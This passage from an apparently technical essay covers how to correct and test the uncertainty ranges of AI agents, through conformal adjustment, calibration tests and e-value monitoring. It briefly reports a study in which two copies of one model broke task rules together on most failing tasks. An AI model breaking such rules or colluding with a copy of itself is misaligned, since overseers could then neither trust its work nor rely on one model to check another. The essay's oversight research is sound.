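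Neither version corrects bias efficiently, because both lower the bottom of the range as well as raising the top, even though all three misses among the ten jobs were overruns. A user can adjust the two ends separately, but this takes more cases because each end of a 90% range then has to be right 95% of the time.

### How many earlier cases does it take?

The required rank can't be higher than n. For a 95% range, 0.95(n + 1) is at most n only if n is at least 19. With 18 cases, the required rank is 19 but there are only 18 distances, so only an infinite range has the guarantee. A 90% range needs at least 9 cases, and a 99% range needs at least 99.

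Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across the sets of earlier cases a user might have collected. With 19 cases, the adjustment for a 95% range is the largest of the 19 distances. True coverage is below a level c only if all 19 distances fall within the smallest fraction c of possible distances. If the cases are independent, the probability of this is c¹⁹, which is 5% when c is 0.854. So about one user in twenty would have ranges that miss at least 14.6% of the time, roughly three times the stated 5%.

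| Stated level | Earlier cases | One set in twenty leaves true coverage below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 72% |
| 95% | 19 | 85% |
| 95% | 99 | 91% |
| 95% | 499 | 93% |
| 99% | 99 | 97% |

A user who wants at most a one-in-twenty chance that coverage falls below 95% needs at least 59 cases and has to use the largest distance among them. Average coverage is then 98%, so most users would get wider ranges than they need.

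Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 cases for each combination of model and subject, but with only 15, the rule gives no finite answer for their 95% ranges. Using the largest of the 15 errors instead would give average coverage of about 94%.

### What the corrections did for language models

Epstein and colleagues calculated the adjustment from 500 estimation puzzles and tested it on another 500. Coverage, which had been about 65% for 99% ranges, rose close to the stated level for every model. The table shows the interval scores before and after the adjustment, with answers measured in powers of ten; lower scores are better.

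| Model | 90% ranges | 95% ranges | 99% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 → 20.8 | 55.6 → 42.7 | 237.6 → 109.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.0 → 21.6 | 63.7 → 43.6 | 321.9 → 122.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28.9 → 23.3 | 59.3 → 42.6 | 318.6 → 125.3 |

The study's summary reports a 54% improvement at the 99% level, which is the figure for GPT-4o-mini. The average over the three models is 59%.

These are large gains, but the corrected 99% ranges are extremely wide. The published scores don't list the widths, but they imply a minimum. Let w be the average width of GPT-4o-mini's corrected 99% ranges. Their score is 109, so the penalty for misses, at 200 per unit of distance, is 109 − w. At the 90% level the penalty is only 20 per unit, so the same ranges would score w + (109 − w)/10. The 90% correction, which is close to the best fixed addition for that level, scored 20.8. If the model's original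 ranges were about the same at both levels, as their nearly identical coverage suggests, the wider ranges can't score much below 20.8, so w is at least about 11. For the puzzle about covering Pennsylvania with pennies, a range that wide might run from ten million pennies to a billion billion.

Hobor and colleagues' correction raised coverage from between 9% and 44% to near 95% for most combinations of model, effort and subject, but it made the ranges four to ten times as wide. They describe the ranges as growing two to five times, but their formula extends the new range by that multiple of the full original width on each side of the estimate. Suppose a model estimates that 30% of a group smokes, with a range of 27% to 33%. The corrected range would run from 18% to 42% with a multiplier of two, and from 0% to 60% with a multiplier of five. The wider of these reflects the likely error better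 than the original range did, but it would be of little use to someone planning a health campaign.

### Why did TokenCast still fall short?

Ouyang and colleagues corrected TokenCast's ranges for token use by adding a fixed amount, calculated separately for each of the four points at which it forecasts. Only the ranges given at the start of a task fell clearly short of 90% coverage, at 82%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

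With only 48 test tasks, the shortfall could be due to chance. Ouyang and colleagues split 240 tasks into five groups and used one group at a time to set the adjustment, so each adjustment was also based on only about 48 earlier cases. If the tasks were independent, one set of that size in twenty would leave true coverage below about 85%. But the researchers pooled results over all five groups and repeated the split three times, which should have evened out much of this variation.

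The 48 test tasks were also not a random sample of the 240. Ouyang and colleagues had chosen them for extra runs by taking about two from each software project, regardless of how many tasks the project supplied. Software repairs made up half of the 48 but 60% of the 240. A mismatch like this matters more when the correction adds a fixed number of tokens, because an extra 100,000 is a lot for an exam question that takes 50,000 and very little for a document task that takes 770,000. The published results don't separate these explanations.

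### Scaling the stated spread

A simpler correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by one number, c. For normal forecasts, the log score on past jobs is best when c² equals the average of z². For the ten jobs, c is √2.34, or 1.53. The 90% ranges extend 2.5 stated standard deviations either way, compared with 3.1 under the conformal correction.

Scaling requires no minimum number of cases and corrects every confidence level at once, but it depends on the assumed shape of the errors. If errors follow Student's t with five degrees of freedom and the scaled standard deviation is exactly right, normal 90% ranges contain 91% of outcomes, but 99% ranges contain only 98% and so miss twice as often as they should. Small samples also make c unreliable. With ten jobs from an agent whose stated spreads are correct and whose errors are normal, c falls between 0.57 and 1.43 in 95% of samples,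 so scaling could nearly halve a correct spread.

Epstein and colleagues describe a similar method for GPT-4o-mini's internal probabilities. They raise each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1, so a T above 1 spreads the distribution out. The method can use only the answers the provider lists, of which there are at most 20, and no value of T gives probability to an answer missing from the list. Ranges built from the internal probabilities scored worse than the conformal ones at all three levels. At the 99% level, the scores were 191.0 for the internal probabilities and 109.0 for the conformal ranges.

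### Training the model to give better ranges

Developers can also train the model itself, which could in principle teach it which jobs are hard to predict. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the Sokoban puzzles from BAGEN. Before training, its ranges for remaining tokens contained 10.5% of outcomes. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised that to between 26% and 53% for most versions, depending on how wide the ranges in the examples were. Examples with ranges 1,000 tokens wide raised it to over 90%, but the midpoints of the model's ranges were then typically off by 170%. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and gets a reward for good ones, produced ranges that contained 47% of outcomes, with a typical error of 28%.

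The same model reached 57% on search questions and 78.5% on warehouse costs, so the 47% is not a general limit. The Sokoban result also doesn't show how well a model could learn to state honest 90% ranges, because BAGEN's reward is improper.

Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning collapsed. The model either called every puzzle impossible or produced answers in an invalid format. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model needs examples because useful rewards are too rare at first. The size of the rewards also supports this explanation. If half the training puzzles were impossible, as in the test set, a model that always answered "impossible" would average 0.1. An untrained model that always gave a range, and was right on 10.5% of the solvable puzzles, could average at most 0.5 × 0.105 × 1.8, or about 0.09, even if every correct range were perfectly tight.

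*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the whole set of answers by its CRPS, a proper score. Rewarding each answer for its own accuracy would push every answer towards the median and remove the spread, whereas the CRPS gives credit for spread. After training, the models' uncertainty matched their errors better, and their combined estimates were more accurate.

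*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) uses the probabilities of the digits that a model writes. For example, the chance that a two-digit number is below 42 is the chance that the first digit is below 4, plus the chance that it is 4 and the next digit is 0 or 1. A developer can therefore calculate the exact probability the model gives to "more than 30 hours" and train it on jobs that somebody stopped at 30 hours, without treating 30 hours as their full length. The same calculation lets a developer train the model on the CRPS.

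*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) directly compares rewards for yes-or-no forecasts. On 965 new questions, every version of a model trained on one of these rewards had a better Brier score and better calibration than the original, and training on the log score gave the best calibration. It is not known whether that ranking holds for numerical estimates, but the CRPS penalizes narrow distributions only lightly, which is a reason to test the log score there too.

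### What a correction leaves unchanged

Conformal adjustment restores average coverage but doesn't help the system distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are easy and half are hard. Its errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 hour for easy jobs and 10 hours for hard ones, but it states the same width for all of them. After correction with plenty of data, its 90% ranges extend 12.8 hours either way. They contain practically every easy outcome and 80% of the hard ones, so overall coverage is 90%. But the ranges for easy jobs are almost eight times as wide as necessary, and those for hard jobs miss twice as often as stated.

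Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, cite proofs that limit what any such method can guarantee for each kind of case separately. They instead group cases by the forecast itself. In the simplest version, the user sorts past jobs into bins by estimate, such as short, medium and long, and forecasts a new job from the actual outcomes in its bin. This produces a narrow band of distributions, guaranteed to include one that is calibrated within the bin and not only on average. In tests on European temperatures and on the length of stays in Swiss intensive care, this method and a smoother version outperformed existing conformal systems. However, each bin needs at least 19 cases to give a finite 95% range. Binning also can't separate easy jobs from hard ones if their forecasts look the same.

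A correction also goes out of date when a provider updates a model or a team takes on a new kind of work, because the old errors are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. Ouyang and colleagues measured how much such changes worsen TokenCast's single estimates. When the agents ran on different software, its errors at the start of a task were 25% larger than if it had trained on runs from that software. If normally distributed errors grow by 25% and the ranges stay the same, coverage falls from 90% to 81%. Turning off GPT-5.4's reasoning made the errors for single calls 37% larger, and retraining with 20 tasks under the new setting removed nearly all of the increase. A user can likewise recalculate a conformal adjustment after each change, but 20 new cases are barely enough for a 95% range and far too few for a 99% one.

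## What test should a high-stakes deployment set?

The right test depends on the decision the forecast informs. Suppose a manager budgets hours for a job, and an hour of overrun costs nine times as much as an unused hour. The pinball score for a 90% quantile likewise penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, so the manager should set the budget at the 90th percentile.

If errors are normally distributed, a manager who wants only 10% of jobs to overrun must add 1.28 standard deviations to the mean. If the agent reports half the true standard deviation of its errors, the manager adds only 0.64 true standard deviations, and about 26% of jobs overrun.

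| Cost of an overrun hour (idle hour = 1) | Best budget | Overruns if stated spread is half the true one | Extra cost if spread is half | Extra cost if spread is double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90th percentile | 26% | 26% | 47% |
| 99 | 99th percentile | 12% | 171% | 75% |

At a cost ratio of 9, an agent that doubles its spread is more expensive than one that halves it. So the higher cost of overruns doesn't by itself justify a test that ignores excess caution. The case for such a test is much stronger at a ratio of 99, or when a large overrun does harm that no reserve can repair. Excess caution is also easier to notice, because the manager sees an inflated budget before the job starts.

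The test should check the quantile that the decision uses. A central 90% range ends at the 95th percentile, and its coverage counts very early finishes as misses. If an agent's means are half a standard deviation too low, its central 90% ranges still contain 86% of outcomes, but 22% of jobs exceed the 90th-percentile budget rather than 10%. Four of the ten invented jobs exceed their budgets, and an honest agent would have four or more overruns only 1.3% of the time. Three jobs fall outside their central ranges, and an honest agent would have three or more such misses 7% of the time. However, the two tests would agree if job 6 had not gone over its budget by about four minutes. An evaluator has to choose the quantile before seeing any outcomes.

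### Tests that forgive caution and small errors

A high-stakes deployment needs a pass-or-fail test with a known probability of failing a good system. Valentin builds such a test by making four choices: the form of the forecast, the measure of mismatch, the hypothesis and the testing procedure. Two changes to the hypothesis adapt the test to safety.

The first makes the test one-sided, so it rejects an agent only when its ranges contain too few outcomes. An agent with needlessly wide ranges therefore passes. Valentin applies this test at individual confidence levels or, using folded PIT values, at all levels together.

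The second change deals with large samples. If an agent's standard deviations are 3% too small, its 90% ranges contain 89% of outcomes, which hardly matters to a planner. But a test based on the size of the errors would reject this agent about half the time with 1,500 forecasts, and almost always with many more. Valentin therefore adds a tolerance, typically 1 to 5 percentage points, and rejects an agent only if its coverage falls short by more than that.

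The same two-point tolerance is far looser at high confidence levels. A 90% range can miss 12% of the time instead of 10%, but a 99% range can miss 3% of the time instead of 1%, which is three times the stated rate. The test also adds an allowance for chance, so with 365 outcomes and the same tolerance, the folded test passes an agent whose 90% ranges contained only 82% of outcomes. For a high-stakes quantile, it would be safer to set the tolerance as a multiple of the miss rate, such as "at most 1.5 times the stated rate", and to test that quantile alone.

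Valentin's weather forecasts failed the two-sided test on ordinary PIT values but passed the one-sided folded test, so the choice of hypothesis changed the result. The forecasts came from a simple model that used the previous 30 days to predict the next day's high temperature throughout 2016, with an average stated standard deviation of 3.2°C. A forecasting scientist would want the two-sided test, because it shows that the distributions are wrong and the model needs work. A safety engineer who only needs to know whether the ranges are wide enough would want the one-sided test. A gas supplier that runs short only on unexpectedly cold days should use the two-sided test, since forecasts that were consistently too warm would hurt it even if the central ranges had the right coverage.

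The engineer's pass also depended on the choice of test. The separate tests at 18 levels rejected the same forecasts, but passed them when given a two-point tolerance. Deployers should therefore write down the tolerance and the reason for it in advance.

### Who has to prove what?

Under all these tests, an agent counts as calibrated until the data show otherwise, so it is easier to pass with few outcomes. With ten outcomes, an agent whose 90% ranges contain only 70% of outcomes passes the hit-count test about two times in three. A developer could therefore make a pass more likely by collecting less data.

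The test should presume that the agent is not good enough unless the data show that it is. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) tested human experts this way in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*. To pass, an expert needed results showing that the true coverage of their 90% ranges was between 85% and 95%. Showing this takes far more than the 10 to 30 questions that experts are usually asked in such exercises. In one set of forecasts for a Japanese nuclear waste programme, the best expert's 90% ranges contained 14 of 16 answers, which is as close to 90% as 16 questions allow. That result fell on the test's boundary, where a random draw decides whether an expert passes, and this expert failed.

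A safety test can drop the upper limit and check only whether coverage is high enough. If true coverage is c, the chance of n hits in a row is cⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least c, n must therefore be large enough that cⁿ is below 0.05. The last two columns of the table allow for some misses.

| Coverage to prove | Outcomes needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
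|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Nuclear engineers know this calculation as Wilks' formula. A German safety institute introduced it to their field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017). Engineers run a reactor simulation 59 times and use the highest result as a limit. They can be 95% confident that this limit is at or above the 95th percentile of possible results. As with a conformal adjustment based on 59 past errors, the limit is usually higher than it needs to be. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) put the average limit for a normal curve at 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, 41% higher than the true 95th percentile of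 1.645.

Good agents often fail the reversed test too. An agent whose true coverage is 95% has only a 23% chance of getting 29 hits in a row, so it would usually fail to show that its coverage is at least 90%. Giving that agent an 80% chance of passing takes about 180 outcomes, with up to 11 misses allowed.

Repeated attempts can undermine the proof. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object to the nuclear method because a second set of runs can easily give a higher limit than the first. With two sets of equal size, this happens half the time. Similarly, an agent with exactly 90% coverage passes the 29-hit test about 5% of the time, but a developer who tries ten times on fresh jobs has a 38% chance of at least one pass. The test should count every attempt, including abandoned ones.

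### When there are too few outcomes

A firm that takes on three large projects a year would need about 100 years to reach 299 of them. It can instead look for other evidence or limit the damage from a bad forecast, but each option rests on an assumption that the firm should state.

**Proxy tasks.** The firm can test the agent on many smaller or older jobs with known outcomes. This assumes that the agent misjudges its errors by about the same factor on these jobs as on the real ones, which is doubtful. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage differed greatly between population statistics and future events. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar problem with TokenCast. On an unfamiliar type of task, its errors were 31% larger than the agent's own for estimates before each call, and 47% larger for estimates of the rest of the task. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, they were 18% and 15% smaller.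 It is therefore worth collecting even a few real cases alongside the proxies.

Blatman and colleagues list inequalities that hold for almost any distribution. They show that a budget three standard deviations above the mean keeps the chance of an overrun to 10% or less. Two standard deviations are enough if the distribution has a single peak, and 1.28 are enough if it is normal. The guarantees for three and two standard deviations hold only if the stated mean and standard deviation are right. If the agent states half its true standard deviation, both guarantees weaken from 10% to 31%.

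A person can review each forecast before anyone relies on it. The reviewer must be able to recognise a range that is too narrow, but software developers and other experts often give such ranges themselves. Reviewers should at least write down their own estimate before seeing the agent's, since model answers can make people more overconfident.

A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for an independent check. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two copies of one model working in sequence. On 90% of the tasks where either copy broke a rule, both did. Some failures may have passed from the first copy to the second, but the overlap was still about 84% when the copies never saw each other's work. Using a different model for the second step reduced it only to between 74% and 79%. This evidence is indirect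 because the experiment tested rule-following rather than forecasting, but it is a reason not to count an AI reviewer as an independent check.

**Staged limits.** The firm can start with jobs whose worst overrun it can afford, and raise the limit as the record grows. This assumes that large jobs resemble small ones. A spending cap also limits the loss from each job, but only if stopping a job halfway is safe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent's actions pass through a control that the agent cannot disable or alter, and the cap could work this way.

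Updated forecasts can make a cap less wasteful. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 software repairs by GPT-5.4 and stopped runs according to TokenCast's latest forecast. Stopping runs this way used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and just as many runs reached their recorded end. They didn't measure how many of those runs had solved the task.

### Monitoring with e-values

A manager will want to check a deployed agent's outcomes as they arrive, but ordinary tests don't allow this. Someone who repeats a 5% test after every job and stops at the first rejection will eventually reject even an honest agent. If the manager instead waits until the end of the year, a bias in the first half can cancel an opposite one in the second, as Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*.

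An e-value is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the agent is calibrated. The manager can build one by comparing two explanations of each result, such as that the agent's 90% ranges contain 90% of outcomes, as they should, or that they contain only 70%.

- A miss has a probability of 30% under the alternative and 10% if the agent is calibrated, so it multiplies the evidence by 3.
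- A hit has probabilities of 70% and 90%, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.78.

For a calibrated agent, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the running product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 has an expected final amount of at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The manager can therefore check after every job and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts.

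On the ten invented jobs, the product peaks at 6.0 after job 9 and ends at about 4.6, so there is no alarm. If the three misses had come first, the product would have reached 27 after the third job and raised a valid alarm, even though it would still have ended at about 4.6. Similarly, in the weather example, Valentin's monitor of the 90% ranges crossed 20 somewhere between day 100 and day 150, then fell back as later forecasts did better.

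The choice of alternative matters. The table shows roughly how many jobs it takes for the evidence to reach 20, based on the average growth of its logarithm.

| True coverage of 90% ranges | Alternative set at 70% | Alternative set at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 jobs | 24 jobs |
| 80% | 160 jobs | 67 jobs |
| 85% | usually no alarm | 780 jobs |

An alternative of 80% is a better default, since it is only slightly slower to detect severe overconfidence. A manager can also average the running products for several alternatives, because an average of e-values is still an e-value. Arnold and colleagues avoid choosing an alternative by fitting a curve to the earlier PIT values and multiplying the running product by the curve's height at the next value. Their method also detects bias and excess caution, so an alarm does not necessarily mean the system is overconfident.

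Valentin tested a monitor on a simulated robot that estimated its position using 500 possible locations. The robot drifted in a way its software didn't account for. At each step, the monitor checked whether the true position fell inside a 90% range along a random direction. Each level of drift had 20 runs of 500 steps.

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | none |
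| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

Alarms came sooner and more often as the drift grew, and Valentin considers this the behavior a safety case needs. But even at the highest drift, 11 of 20 runs ended without an alarm. Zero alarms in 20 runs is also weak evidence of a low alarm rate, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove the ranges are wide enough.

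E-values also work when the burden of proof is reversed. Bhardwaj and colleagues use one to certify that a system's reliability is above a set level, starting from the presumption that it isn't. To prove coverage above 90%, a manager could use 98% as the alternative, so that a hit multiplies the evidence by 1.09 and a miss multiplies it by 0.2. The agent would need 36 hits in a row to bring the evidence to 20, and each miss would add about 19 to the number of hits required. With an alternative of 100%, it would need only 29 hits in a row, as in the fixed test, but a single miss would reduce the evidence to zero permanently.

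### Late outcomes and new versions

The argument for e-values requires each range to have a 90% chance of a hit given all the results already counted, though the outcomes don't have to be independent. That condition fails if the agent forecasts five jobs before the first one ends. A single outage that then delays all five multiplies the evidence by 3⁵, or 243.

Arnold and colleagues handle this by splitting the jobs into separate sequences. With five jobs under way at a time, jobs 1, 6 and 11 go into the first sequence, jobs 2, 7 and 12 into the second, and so on. The manager multiplies within each sequence and averages the five products. The alarm threshold also has to rise, and *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the rule for outcomes that arrive k steps late as

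e × ln(k)/α,

where e is 2.718 and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. For k = 5 and α = 5%, the alarm moves from 20 to about 88. The ten invented jobs would then end at 2.6.

Overruns are also the last results to arrive, so if a monitor counts only finished jobs, its early results will mostly be jobs that stayed within budget. A manager who tests budgets can avoid this by recording each result when the budget runs out and counting any job still running as an overrun.

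A firm should start a new monitor whenever the model version changes. After 100 jobs with 10 misses, the old monitor's running product is about 0.00001, so it would take 14 misses in a row to reach the alarm threshold of 20, while a new monitor would take three. Restarting gives each version its own chance of a false alarm, so a firm that expects ten versions and wants a total false-alarm rate of 5% should set each monitor's threshold at 200.

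Any proof of coverage also applies only to the version tested. When Ouyang and colleagues applied TokenCast to an agent model absent from its training data, the errors in its predictions before each call were 2% larger than those from always guessing that model's median. With 20 tasks from the new model, they were 5% smaller. Until a new version has its own record of coverage, the firm can return to the lower limits it started with.

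*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how to validate agents, identifies three things besides the model to monitor for changes: the agent's memory and retrieved documents, the versions of its tools, and the kind of work it receives. A firm can log these and repeat its test after a major change, without waiting for misses to accumulate.

The alarm level should depend on what happens when the alarm goes off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the trade-off between false alarms, which erode users' trust, and missed detections, which let harmful actions proceed. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 100 cuts the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, but if true coverage is 70%, detection takes about 30 jobs instead of 20. A firm could use both levels, starting human review of new forecasts at 20 and halting at 100.
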